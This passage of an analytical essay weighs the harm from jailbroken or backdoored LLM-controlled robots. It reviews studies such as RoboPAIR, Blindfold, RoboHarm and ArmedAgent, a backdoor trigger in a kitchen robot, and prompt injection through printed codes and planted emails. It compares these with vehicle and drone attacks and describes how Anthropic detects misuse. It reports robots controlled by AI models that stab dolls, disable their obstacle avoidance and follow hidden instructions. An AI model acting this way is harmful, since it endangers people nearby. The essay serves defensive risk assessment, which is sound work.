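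For the third system, the Go2 robot dog, a trial counted as a success only if the dog physically did what the researchers asked. In the bomb-delivery task, it walked forward one metre and sat down. Repeating a refused request with fewer details about its purpose worked in 34 of 35 trials, almost as often as RoboPAIR. That is less surprising given how ordinary the movements are. More worryingly, the researchers could get the dog to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in front of it.

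Press coverage made the results sound more physical than they were. Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, wrote that researchers could manipulate self-driving systems into colliding with pedestrians, although no real car was involved. The results are also old. The dog apparently ran on GPT-3.5, from the first generation of ChatGPT, so the 35 out of 35 result is better treated as a historical finding than as an estimate for current robots.

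Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadRobot*, compared text with hardware more directly. They wrote 277 malicious requests for robots and checked whether a model's written output contained the harmful action. With GPT-4 Turbo, direct requests worked 25 percent of the time and three kinds of jailbreak worked 65 to 83 percent. They then connected the model to real robot arms and tried 35 requests. The arms carried out a matching action in about 69 percent of the jailbreak trials and 23 percent of the direct ones.

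The hardware results are close to the text results, which suggests that a simple arm usually carries out its model's commands. But only five of the 35 requests were in the physical harm category. The others covered categories such as fraud, hateful conduct and invasion of privacy. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues write that real harm would require physical access to the robot, a carefully written prompt, no basic safety monitoring, and a setting that already contains the means of harm, such as a weapon within the arm's reach.

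Another study from this period, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), tested whether language models would approve harmful tasks for a robot. Researchers at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham ran the tests entirely in text, and no robot carried out the tasks. The paper reports that models accepted even poisoning and theft when the request described the steps without naming the crime. King's College London's announcement, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), adds that models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair or cane away from its user. The announcement describes this as a study of how robots behave, but the findings are models' judgements that a task is acceptable or feasible.

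### Getting past the safeguards and completing the task

A model can accept a harmful command that the robot then fails to carry out. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two outcomes separately. Its attack, Blindfold, prompts the model for a series of movements that each look harmless alone. The researchers count an attack as successful once it gets past the safeguards, and report what share of those successful attacks the robot completes.

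| Simulated home | Got past the safeguards | Completed, of those that got past | Completed, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | About 72% |
| Phi-4, a smaller open-weight model | 98% | 47% | About 46% |

The robot with Phi-4 completed far fewer of the harmful tasks because Phi-4, the weaker model, wrote worse plans. The first column alone, though, makes that robot look slightly more dangerous.

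Huang and colleagues then tried 20 commands on a real arm controlled by GPT-4o. Eighteen got past the safeguards, and the arm completed 12, even though its built-in safety mode, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, was on throughout. For ethical reasons, they used a toy in place of a person and water in place of toxic liquid, but told the model that both were real. They also gave the model each object's position, which a real attacker could not count on having, so that errors in vision would not spoil the test.

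Half of the 20 commands targeted a person, and these ranged from spraying sauce on someone's face to pouring corrosive liquid on them. The success rate counts both equally. The paper says that the 12 completed tasks caused real-world harm, but the experiment used the toy in place of a real person.

### The same tasks on a simulated and a real robot

Sun, Leet and colleagues ran a much larger hardware test, with 864 trials on a two-armed robot (*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, 2026). Their benchmark, RoboHarm, has five tasks. The robot has to stab a doll lying beside a loaf of bread, put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a lithium power bank in water, or pour together two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed. The researchers made almost no attempt to disguise the requests.

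When asked for written instructions, seven recent models refused 73 percent of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18 to 25 percent of the time, depending on the method of control. The real robot gave similar results. Six models that directed the position of the grippers refused in 18 percent of 612 real trials, compared with 19 percent in simulation. Three of them also controlled the joints directly and refused in 41 percent of 252 real trials, compared with 31 percent in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

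These results complicate the case for worrying about robot jailbreaks in particular. If a model obeys a plain request to stab a doll, a jailbreak adds nothing to what the attacker can do. The robot may still be dangerous, but a defence that only detects jailbreaks would not make it safer. Developers would first have to get the model to refuse the plain request.

Sun and colleagues measured whether models refused. A robot can accept a task and then fail at it, so a refusal rate of 18 percent does not mean that the robot did harm in the other 82 percent of trials. In four of the five tasks, the request sounds ordinary and the models often missed the danger, which is a reason to worry about accidents as much as attacks. Models agreed to heat the can in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, although the same models cite these hazards in text.

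The doll task is the closest to an attack on a person, and the models refused it in 70 of 118 real trials. Of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved, 35 were made because the doll might be a real baby. Some models that stabbed the doll might also have refused to stab a real child, so the test could overstate how dangerous they are. But GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as human-shaped and once described it as a bag of pink food, and it could make the same mistake with a child.

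GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is harder to excuse because, in three attempts, it identified the doll correctly and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused the same task every time in text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stabbing a doll is not violent in itself, but they reasonably treat the change as evidence that safety training in chat did not carry over to the robot. They also note that models may refuse more often when a task looks like a test. If so, refusals would be even rarer outside the laboratory.

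### Coding agents with a robot arm

Sun and Zhang tested coding agents in November 2026 with a benchmark called ArmedAgent. They gave 36 simulated tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, running Astra at three levels of reasoning effort. None of the models refused a task or asked for confirmation. Depending on the model and setting, 72 to 94 percent of runs ended in an unsafe outcome.

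The paper labels that range an attack success rate, but it includes tasks with no attacker, so it is not a jailbreak success rate. Judging by the percentages, 17 tasks, or nearly half, involve a user who means no harm and overlooks a danger. Another eight involve a malicious user, and 11 involve hidden text that misleads the agent. The rate ran from 50 to 100 percent in the malicious tasks, though each figure is based on only seven or eight tasks. In the hidden-text tasks, it ran from 82 to 91 percent.

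The term "unsafe" is also broad. In one task, a planted email leads the agent to lower a joint's rotation limit from 320 degrees to 40. Sun and Zhang count the attack as successful once the agent saves the new setting, and the change reduces the arm's reach. In another task, the robot presses a key that confirms the installation of malicious software, so the harm is to a computer.

No model refused, so runs ended safely only when the robot tried to do the task and failed. These failures were the main protection in this test, and they are likely to become less common as models improve. GPT-6 Astra's unsafe rate rose from 72 percent at low reasoning effort to 94 percent at high effort.

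Sun and Zhang then ran five tasks on a real arm with GPT-6 Astra, once each. In three of them, the arm drew a Nazi flag, an obscene figure and a line of profanity on a whiteboard. In the other two, it rubbed a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue and poured water over one. The paper describes the instruction for the water task both as carrying a cup along a path above the module and as pouring the liquid onto it, so the arm may have spilled the water by accident or poured it as instructed. The paper also calls the damage from the wet tissue "potential" in one place but describes the tests as causing physical damage in another, which leaves it unclear whether the module stopped working. Sun and Zhang present the five runs as evidence that the simulated failures can happen on real hardware, not as an estimate of how often they do.

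### Attacks through the camera and microphone

In the 2024 tests, Robey and colleagues jailbroke the Go2 robot dog by reading commands into Unitree's phone app. A demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 suggests that an attacker may now only need to stand near a robot. A team called BT6 put Google's Gemini Robotics models in control of a Go2 and changed its behaviour using only what it could see and hear. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes a printed code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run at them and jump.

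The Russian headline says the dog attacked a person, but the article reports only that the dog's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. The article mentions no injuries and doesn't give the number of trials. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that this kind of attack is possible, but weak evidence of how reliable or harmful it is. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes research on the same weakness, in which text on signs and posters can take over the decisions of an autonomous machine that reads it.

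### Why a backdoor is not a jailbreak

Researchers at Binghamton University got a kitchen robot to cut a model hand with a fake knife when the user had asked it to cut an apple. They had planted a secret trigger word in the language model that plans the robot's movements. When the request included that word, the model replaced its normal plan with the harmful one (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*).

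This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model before anyone uses it. In a jailbreak, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and finds an input that gets past its safeguards. A backdoor attacker has to get an altered model into the victim's robot, which may be easier than it sounds. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, reports the researchers' concern that many robotics companies use models trained by others. Checking where a model came from would help against this attack, but training it to refuse harmful requests might not, because the attacker can change the model afterwards.

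*MuTRAP* (2025), the paper behind the demonstration, describes experiments with up to 20 triggers, which would let an attacker prepare for many different uses of a robot. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, found that a few poisoned training examples were enough to plant a trigger that disables a real robot during a pick-and-place task. Disabling a robot matters more when someone depends on it than when it is sorting objects on a table.

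Attackers can also take over a robot's software without jailbreaking its language model. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a security conference in Shanghai where a hijacked Unitree G1 humanoid hit a mannequin on the head. A jailbreak can also be the first step in such a takeover. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk for the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, researchers describe using one sentence to jailbreak a humanoid's language model and then gain privileged access to its software. That access is more useful to an attacker than one harmful movement, because software commands can bypass the model's safeguards.

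### The highest level each test reached

The test that came closest to injuring somebody was a YouTube stunt from December 2025. According to VnExpress' *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded*, a humanoid robot refused to shoot the presenter with a pellet gun, then fired when the presenter framed the request as role-play. The pellet hit the presenter in the chest but caused no injury. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* notes that the presenter carefully led the conversation towards that moment. A single video made for entertainment is poor evidence of how often the role-play request would work.

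| Test | Method | Highest level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London and partners | Harmful requests in text | 1 | Models approved the tasks |
| RoboPAIR, Robey and colleagues | Jailbreak | 3 | A robot dog walked one metre and sat down to "deliver" a bomb |
| BadRobot, Zhang and colleagues | Jailbreak | 3 | Robot arms made movements that matched malicious commands |
| Black Hat demonstration, Antipov | Jailbreak through camera and microphone | 3 | A robot dog changed its behaviour after reading an order to run at a person |
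| Disabling trigger, Bühler and Schutera | Backdoor | 3 | A robot arm stopped doing its task |
| Blindfold, Huang and colleagues | Jailbreak | 4 | An arm clipped a toy's hair |
| RoboHarm, Sun and colleagues | Mostly plain requests | 4 | An arm stabbed a doll |
| ArmedAgent, Sun and Zhang | Plain requests on hardware | 4 | An arm wetted a memory module |
| Binghamton test, *MuTRAP* | Backdoor | 4 | A robot cut a model hand with a fake knife |
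| Shanghai demonstration, Activant Capital | Software takeover | 4 | A humanoid hit a mannequin |
| YouTube stunt, VnExpress | Jailbreak | Between 4 and 5 | A pellet hit a person without injuring them |

No survey appears to count how many robot-attack studies used real machines. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* sorts attacks by whether they happen while a model is being trained or in use, and lists the move from simulation to reality as an open problem. None of the 11 tests in the table injured anyone. One stopped at text, four reached real movement, five reached an object or dummy, and one reached a person.

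That count probably makes hardware look more common than it is, because a robot stabbing a doll attracts more attention than a simulation. The number of trials within each study shows the balance better. Blindfold used 187 commands in simulation and 20 on the real arm. ArmedAgent had nearly 180 simulated runs and five real ones. RoboHarm is the exception, with more real trials (864) than simulated ones (700).

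Of the five tests in the table that reached level 4, only Blindfold clearly used a jailbreak. The others relied on a backdoor, a software takeover or requests that the model obeyed without much persuasion.

### How simulation can overstate or understate harm

A simulated robot usually has more information about its surroundings than a real one. In the simulated home that Huang and colleagues used, the software keeps a list of objects and their relations, and the robot acts by calling preset functions. A real robot has to recognise the phone, find the oven and keep hold of the phone on the way. Blindfold completed 72 percent of all attempts in simulation and 60 percent on the real arm. With only 20 real trials, the true rate on the arm could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. The measured rate on the arm would probably have been lower if the researchers had not supplied the objects'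 positions.

Simulations also tend to leave out the equipment that stops real robots. Factories put fences around robot arms, and many arms slow down or halt when they meet resistance. A fence might stop an attack that succeeds in simulation. This objection is weaker for robots that work among people. The Oxford Martin School article *AI robots can go rogue* argues that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine that works out its behaviour as it goes.

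In RoboHarm, simulation predicted fairly well how often each model would refuse on the real robot, a decision the model makes from images and text. Simulation was less accurate when models controlled the joints directly. Under joint control on the real robot, GPT-6 Astra refused half of the toaster trials because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. It never did so in simulation, so simulation made the model look less cautious than it was.

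In other ways, simulation makes robots look safer. A simulated room contains only what the researchers put there, so no child runs in and nobody leans across the table while the arm is moving. George Pappas, one of the researchers behind RoboPAIR, points out in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. A test with no hands near the mug would record both movements as safe.

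Unplanned contact also happens without any attacker. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a humanoid that was copying a person's movements when it kicked an engineer and caused pain. An experiment that scores only the intended harm would miss such an injury. For example, if a robot tried to stab a doll but dropped the knife and cut a bystander's foot, the researchers would record a failed attack.

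### Why researchers do not test for injury

No experiment reaches the top level, largely because running one would be unethical. A university ethics board would not approve a test of whether a jailbroken robot can break somebody's arm. For this reason, Huang and colleagues used a toy and the Binghamton team used a fake knife. Because the researchers designed these experiments to prevent injuries, the absence of injuries is no evidence that robots are safe.

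Better dummies would narrow the gap. Carmakers can't test crashes on people either, so they use dummies with sensors that measure the force on the head and chest, which lets engineers estimate how badly a person would have been injured. A toy or a plastic hand shows that the robot made contact, but not whether the contact would have bruised or killed someone. Robot tests that measured force and compared it with what a human body can withstand could come close to the top level without endangering anyone.

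Researchers could also study real incidents, as they do with plane crashes. Investigators would need to know what instructions the robot's model received and whether anyone had tampered with them. Otherwise they could attribute an injury from a jailbreak to a malfunction, and the records would show no attacks even if some had occurred.

### An attack success rate is not a probability of injury

The main mistake people make with these studies is to read a 90 percent attack success rate as a 90 percent chance that somebody gets hurt. The rate usually covers only the first part of the chain. For a robot that could hurt a person, the full calculation is roughly:

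**Chance of injury per attempt = chance the model accepts × chance the robot completes the action × chance a person is in the way × chance the contact injures them**

Each factor applies only to attempts that got through the earlier ones. The first two come from the Blindfold test on the real arm. The model accepted 18 of 20 commands, and the arm completed 12 of those 18, so their product is 0.6. The other two have to be guesses. If a person is in the way one time in five, and the contact injures them half of the time, the chance of injury is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6 percent, compared with an attack success rate of 90 percent.

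An attacker who can watch the robot and wait for the right moment would be more likely to injure someone. If someone is in the way nine times in ten, the chance of injury rises to 27 percent. The result depends so heavily on the last two factors that raising the success rate from 90 to 100 percent would make little difference, yet most studies concentrate on that rate.

The earlier estimate for robots gave each of three steps an invented 0.7 chance of success, for a total of 0.34. The Blindfold result can also replace the figures for the first two steps, planning the movement and carrying it out. Blindfold's arm completed both for 12 of 18 accepted commands, or 0.67, compared with the 0.49 estimated for the two steps together. Using that result would raise the total to 0.47. This supports the view that a robot jailbreak has a short path to harm, but the test was small, the researchers helped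 the model find the objects, and no experiment has measured the last step.

None of these experiments provides much evidence about how many people a jailbroken robot could harm. In the hardware tests, the reported harm came from one machine at a time, except in the Shanghai takeover, which also spread to nearby robots. In several of the tests, the machine was a tabletop robot arm.

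## Subtracting what cars and consumer drones already allow

Anyone who wants to hurt strangers and can drive could use a car, and hundreds of armed groups already use drones. The uplift from a robot jailbreak is only what the robot adds beyond the best of these alternatives, and that may be little even when the robot is dangerous.

### The record of vehicle attacks

*Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counted 270 attacks worldwide between 2013 and July 2025. These killed 480 people and injured 2,757, an average of 1.8 deaths and 10.2 injuries per attack. The count leaves out attacks on people the driver knew, road rage between drivers, and incidents in 2020 in which people drove at Black Lives Matter protesters. Some attackers also used guns or knives, so the vehicle may not have caused every death.

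A few attacks account for much of the total. In Nice, France, a man drove a truck through a Bastille Day crowd in July 2016 and killed 86 people. Without that attack, the average falls to about 1.5 deaths. The 85 US attacks killed 56 people in total. The deadliest, in New Orleans on January 1, 2025, killed 14 people and injured 57, and a 2017 attack in New York killed 8. The other 83 attacks killed 34 people, so at least 49 of them killed nobody.

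More recent attacks fit the same pattern. DW's *Berlin Pride* (2026) lists two in Germany in 2026, one in Leipzig that killed two people and one in Berlin that killed one. ABC News' *Car rams pedestrians in northern France* (2026) reported another that August, with at least one person dead and 10 injured. DW also lists a much deadlier attack by a single driver, who killed 38 people with a small SUV in Zhuhai, China, in November 2024.

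An attack with an ordinary truck has already caused harm on a scale that some AI rules treat as catastrophic. The attack in Nice passed the 50-death cutoff in OpenAI's newer framework. Other vehicle attacks may have passed California's cutoff, which also counts serious injuries. In Magdeburg, Germany, for example, a driver killed six people and injured about 300 in December 2024.

Police have few chances to stop such an attack in advance. *Into the Crowd*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that the preparations usually involve no crime. Physical protection is more promising. Jenkins and Butterworth conclude that keeping vehicles away from large gatherings is effective, and that checks on people who rent large vehicles can help but are difficult.

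The world has more than a billion motor vehicles but only a little over 20 recorded attacks using them a year, so a shortage of machines isn't what keeps the number low. Giving people who already have cars access to robots would probably not produce many more attacks, unless the robots offered them something cars don't.

### Drone attacks outside conventional war

Most drone strikes are military, so they are weak evidence of what a private attacker could do. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026) finds that recorded strikes rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, and counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one. Security Management's *Global Peacefulness is Deteriorating* (2026) puts the totals at 364 strikes in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for about four in five strikes since 2018.

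Death tolls from civil wars can also overstate the harm someone could do with drones in a peaceful city, because that person lacks the foreign suppliers that armed forces have. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The army got its drone technology from several foreign countries, and its opponents got theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates.

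*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) records 1,122 drone attacks by non-state groups between 2006 and 2023. They killed 494 people, an average of 0.79 per attack across the 623 with a known death toll. Two attacks that also involved missiles account for 200 of those deaths, and without them the average is just under 0.5. The attacks were also largely part of wars, as half targeted the military and groups with ties to Iran, such as the Houthis in Yemen, carried out more than half.

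Attacks by criminal and rebel groups in Latin America are a somewhat closer comparison. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises a count of 221 attacks in Mexico between 2021 and 2025, mostly with small commercial drones that carried explosives. Only 27 of the attacks killed anyone. They killed 77 people in total, an average of 0.35 deaths per attack across all 221.

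The average was lower still in Colombia, where the defence ministry counted 333 effective drone attacks in 2025, up from 61 in 2024, according to the United Nations Mine Action Service, UNMAS (2026). Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'* gives the ministry's casualty figures for 2025 as 20 killed and 297 injured, or about 0.06 deaths per attack. The Guardian reported that the conflict monitor ACLED had counted only 149 attacks, but even that count would give an average of 0.13.

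Individual attacks can be much worse. EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, lists a drone attack on a police helicopter near Medellín in August 2025 that killed at least 12 people. Using more drones does not necessarily kill more people, though. First Post's *Colombia* reports that in September 2026 attackers sent at least 20 drones carrying explosives against a Colombian garrison and killed three soldiers. Civilians would have had less protection than the soldiers, but the result is a reason to doubt that the harm from a hijacked robot fleet would grow in proportion to its size.

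The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 terrorist attacks of all kinds in 2025, or 1.9 per attack. Vehicle attacks kill about as many people each, and the drone attacks in Mexico and Colombia kill far fewer.

### Comparing the machines

The table compares four machines that a private person can buy. The prices of the car, drone and humanoid are rough retail figures, and the harm column covers only deliberate attacks and tests.

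| Machine | Price | Availability | Skill needed | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Several thousand dollars used; much less to rent | Most adults in rich countries own one or can rent or borrow one | Ordinary driving | 1.8 deaths and 10.2 injuries per attack; 86 deaths in the worst |
| Consumer drone | A few hundred to about $2,000 | Ordinary shops, with some national restrictions | Little to fly it; far more to make it a weapon | 0.35 deaths per attack in Mexico and about 0.06 in Colombia, with explosives |
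| Robot dog | From about $3,500 | Online and from specialist sellers | Little to steer it from an app | No injuries in the published tests described earlier |
| Humanoid robot | From roughly $5,000 for a small model to well over $15,000 | Online, but still uncommon | Little to make it walk; more to make it handle objects | One person hit by a pellet, without injury |

A robot dog costs about as much as an old used car, but the car at city speeds carries thousands of times as much kinetic energy. A humanoid costs more, and its hands give it more ways to hurt one person but not many more ways to hurt a crowd.

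The drone is the cheapest machine in the table and is easy to get. A researcher quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) says cartels face fewer limits buying drone parts in ordinary shops than buying firearms. But the price leaves out the explosives, which are illegal in most places and hard to obtain. The deaths in Mexico and Colombia therefore show what organised armed groups can do with drones, and most individuals could do much less.

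### The subtraction for an attacker who is present and willing

For an attacker who is in the same city as the intended victims, can drive and accepts the risk of prison or death, the best alternative to a robot is usually a car. The average vehicle attack kills or injures 12 people. The earlier estimate for a jailbroken robot, which combined the Blindfold test with a guess about the final step, was a 0.47 chance of injuring one person. The formula for added harm therefore gives 0.47 − 12, or about −11.5 casualties per attempt.

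The negative number means that an attacker who used the robot instead of the car would hurt fewer people. An attacker trying to do the most harm would use the car, so the jailbreak adds no harm.

Both figures are rough. The average of 12 probably leaves out many unreported failed attempts, and the 0.47 is partly invented. But the conclusion can hold despite large errors. If the true average for cars were only a tenth as high, it would still be more than twice the robot's figure.

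If an attacker wants to hurt one particular person instead of a crowd and can get close to them, a robot again adds little because the attacker could use a kitchen knife. Jailbreaking a self-driving car also adds little when the attacker could drive instead. The same is true for robot owners, who can already steer their machines without a jailbreak.

### When a robot gives an attacker something new

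**The attacker is far away.** An attacker in another country cannot drive a car into a warehouse, and a typical consumer drone has a range of only a few kilometres. The baseline for hurting the workers there is therefore close to zero, so if the attacker can reach a robot in the warehouse through a planted email, nearly all of the harm counts as added. Many attempts to reach the robot would fail. If one in ten succeeded, the added harm would be about 0.05 casualties per attempt.

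That is a small number, but distance also makes repeated attempts easier. One person could send the same hidden instruction to hundreds of robots without leaving home. At 0.05 casualties per attempt, about 250 attempts would hurt as many people as one average vehicle attack. The jailbreak would then increase the number of attempts, which is the first term in the formula.

But a distant attacker could instead break into the robot's software directly, as in the Shanghai demonstration, or attack a hospital's computers. The jailbreak then adds only its advantages over those methods, such as requiring less technical skill. Drones may also become a better alternative. Small Wars Journal reports that researchers expect satellite links to give cartels remote access to them from anywhere in the world, which would shrink the robot's advantage.

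Barriers, locks and guards keep out cars and strangers, but they don't stop a robot that the victim has bought and brought inside. Suppose an outsider has a 0.01 chance of injuring a particular person inside a secure building. If jailbreaking a robot in the building raises that chance to 0.47, the uplift is 0.46. An employee who can already walk up to that person gains almost nothing from the jailbreak.

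Uplift in this case depends on how well protected the victim is. If a city puts barriers around its markets, a car can do less harm there, so a robot that works behind the barriers has a greater relative advantage. The barriers are still worth building because they prevent far more harm than the robot could add. This added advantage matters most where people cannot easily move away, as in a hospital or a care home.

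About 27 percent of the attackers in Jenkins and Butterworth's records died, and a driver who survives can expect a long prison sentence. Someone unwilling to accept either outcome would probably not use a car. For that attacker, the baseline to subtract is the harm they could already do from a distance, not the 12 casualties of an average vehicle attack.

For an armed group, the best alternative to a jailbroken robot is often a drone. Global Issues' *Armed Drone Attacks on Humanitarian Aid Efforts Put Future at Risk* (2025) describes a report in which the research organisation Insecurity Insight warns that drone attacks carry minimal risk to their operators. Colombia's 317 casualties in 333 attacks average about 0.95 per attack, twice the estimate for a jailbroken robot. The ministry counted only effective attacks, so the average for all attempts would be lower, but a group that already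 has drones and explosives would still have little reason to switch to robots.

The result is different for an individual who has no explosives and fears arrest. That person may have no good way to hurt anyone from a distance, in which case the robot's full 0.47 would count as added. How many people are in this position depends partly on whether a robot would hide them from investigators.

One attack can meet all three conditions. A stranger abroad could use a planted email to take over a care home's own robot, and no car, drone or knife would let them do the same thing. Defenders should worry more about this attack than about someone who buys a robot dog and takes it to a crowded square, although the second is easier to picture.

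### Why textbooks leave more room for uplift

One objection is that the same subtraction should apply to weapons information, with search engines and textbooks as the baseline instead of cars, since they already contain most of what a jailbreak reveals. This objection is often right for attacks with conventional weapons, and probably was in the Las Vegas case. Someone who wants to kill ten people also has a car available, so even a good answer about explosives may add little to the harm they can do.

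The comparison does not hold for the most destructive weapons. A driver needs almost nothing besides a car to hurt people, but someone who has read a virology textbook still has nearly all the steps towards a biological weapon ahead of them. A novice with access to a library therefore has a very low chance of causing an epidemic, and no consumer product comes close to doing it for them.

A jailbreak can add at most roughly *h* × (1 − *p*₀) to the expected harm of one attempt, where *h* is the harm from a successful attack and *p*₀ is the chance of success without the jailbreak. For one robot, *h* is usually one or a few people hurt, and a driver can already hurt more than that. For an epidemic, *h* could be millions of people and *p*₀ is close to zero, so the most a jailbreak could add is almost all of *h*.

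Even a very small gain matters at that scale. In Righetti's model, an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people. If a jailbreak raised an attacker's chance of starting an epidemic by one in a million, it would add about 2.5 expected deaths per attempt, more than the average vehicle attack kills.

The jailbreak may not provide uplift even where there is room for it, and Active Site's trial found no significant benefit for novices. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, so it was nowhere near sensitive enough to detect a gain of one in a million.

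## Accounting for attribution and deterrence

Comparing a jailbreak with a car or a textbook shows how much harm each attempt adds. Total harm also depends on how many people try, and people who expect the police to identify them may decide not to. Attribution, which means establishing who was responsible, can therefore reduce harm even when nobody could have stopped the attack.

### How fear of identification changes the estimate

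A common theory in criminology treats crime as a choice between gains and losses. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) give a simple version in which a crime is more likely when the chance of success times the gain is greater than the chance of failure times the loss. An offender who expects to succeed four times in five will go ahead if the gain is more than a quarter of the loss. If the expected chance falls to one in five, the gain has to be more than four times the loss. These chances are the offender's own estimates, so a high arrest rate deters only offenders who know about it.

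To include deterrence in the estimate, let *d* be the share of would-be attackers who give up because they fear identification. The added annual harm is then *N* × (1 − *d*) × (*p*₁*h*₁ − *p*₀*h*₀), where *N* is now the number of people who would try if they did not fear identification.

In the invented figures used earlier, weapons information added 20 deaths a year and robots added three. Suppose those figures ignore deterrence, and that fear of identification deters 60 percent of robot attackers but only 10 percent of people seeking weapons information. Robots would then add 1.2 deaths a year and weapons information 18, so the ratio of weapons-information deaths to robot deaths would rise from about 7 to 15. Deterrence could instead narrow the gap, but even if it deterred no robot attackers, it would have to deter 85 percent of people seeking weapons information to make the two risks equal.

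Deterrence does not make the victims safer if an attacker who gives up on a robot uses a car instead. Closing an attacker's account partway through a project lowers the chance of success, *p*₁. It does not deter the attempt, which has already begun, so an analyst who also reduced the number of attempts would count the closure twice.

### Traces of a robot attack

Someone who buys a robot usually leaves a payment record and a delivery address, and a robot that works through a phone app may also require an account. If the robot's language model runs on a company's servers, the company may have a copy of the request and the time it arrived. The manufacturer may have telemetry, the data the robot sends back about its movements and condition. Cameras on the robot or in the building may have filmed the attacker. The robot often stays where it hurt someone, and investigators can examine its memory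 and serial number.

Nobody appears to have published an investigation of a real attack with a jailbroken robot, so it is unclear how often these records would exist or how quickly investigators could use them to identify anyone. Conventional weapons are the nearest precedent. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically uncovered weapons development from recovered hardware and public sources. Investigators could also recover hardware from a robot attack, but only after the harm had occurred.

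### Traces of a search for weapons information

Someone who questions a chatbot on a company's servers leaves a record of the conversation and the account, which lasts as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, and identifies who is responsible where the evidence allows. Its measures against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Chat records can also help after an attack, as when police in Las Vegas reported what the bomber had asked ChatGPT.

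When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the provider has nothing to examine. In one of the conventional-weapons cases in Anthropic's report, a researcher in China used Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare while also running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could detect the work that went through Claude, but it would have had nothing to detect if the researcher had used only the private model. Suppliers or colleagues might still notice the later steps of a weapons project.

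### Five biology cases from September 2026

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

| Research | What Anthropic found | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for work to enhance the chikungunya virus | A classifier blocked the request, and investigators linked it to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Claude is unavailable | Nothing on the blocked requests; later, editing of research documents |
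| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks | Mainly clerical help with analysis and planning, from Anthropic's weakest class of models |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour |
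| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them | The project had state support and a stated medical purpose | Extensive help, largely unimpeded by the classifier |
| The redesign of several toxins | The researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports | Extensive help, largely unimpeded by the classifier |

Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to adjust its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that had provided access, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days, then changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

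The scientists' intentions are much less clear. Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The same research could help someone develop a vaccine, a painkiller or a weapon, and the report notes that scientists may not know the purpose of their programme. Many researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

Outside experts disagree about how alarming the cases are. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release and called the findings "chilling" and the work state-sponsored. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who says nobody can determine from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. To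 judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and any other evidence of such a programme. The scientists' secrecy is also ambiguous, since they may simply have wanted the best available tools in a country where Claude is blocked.

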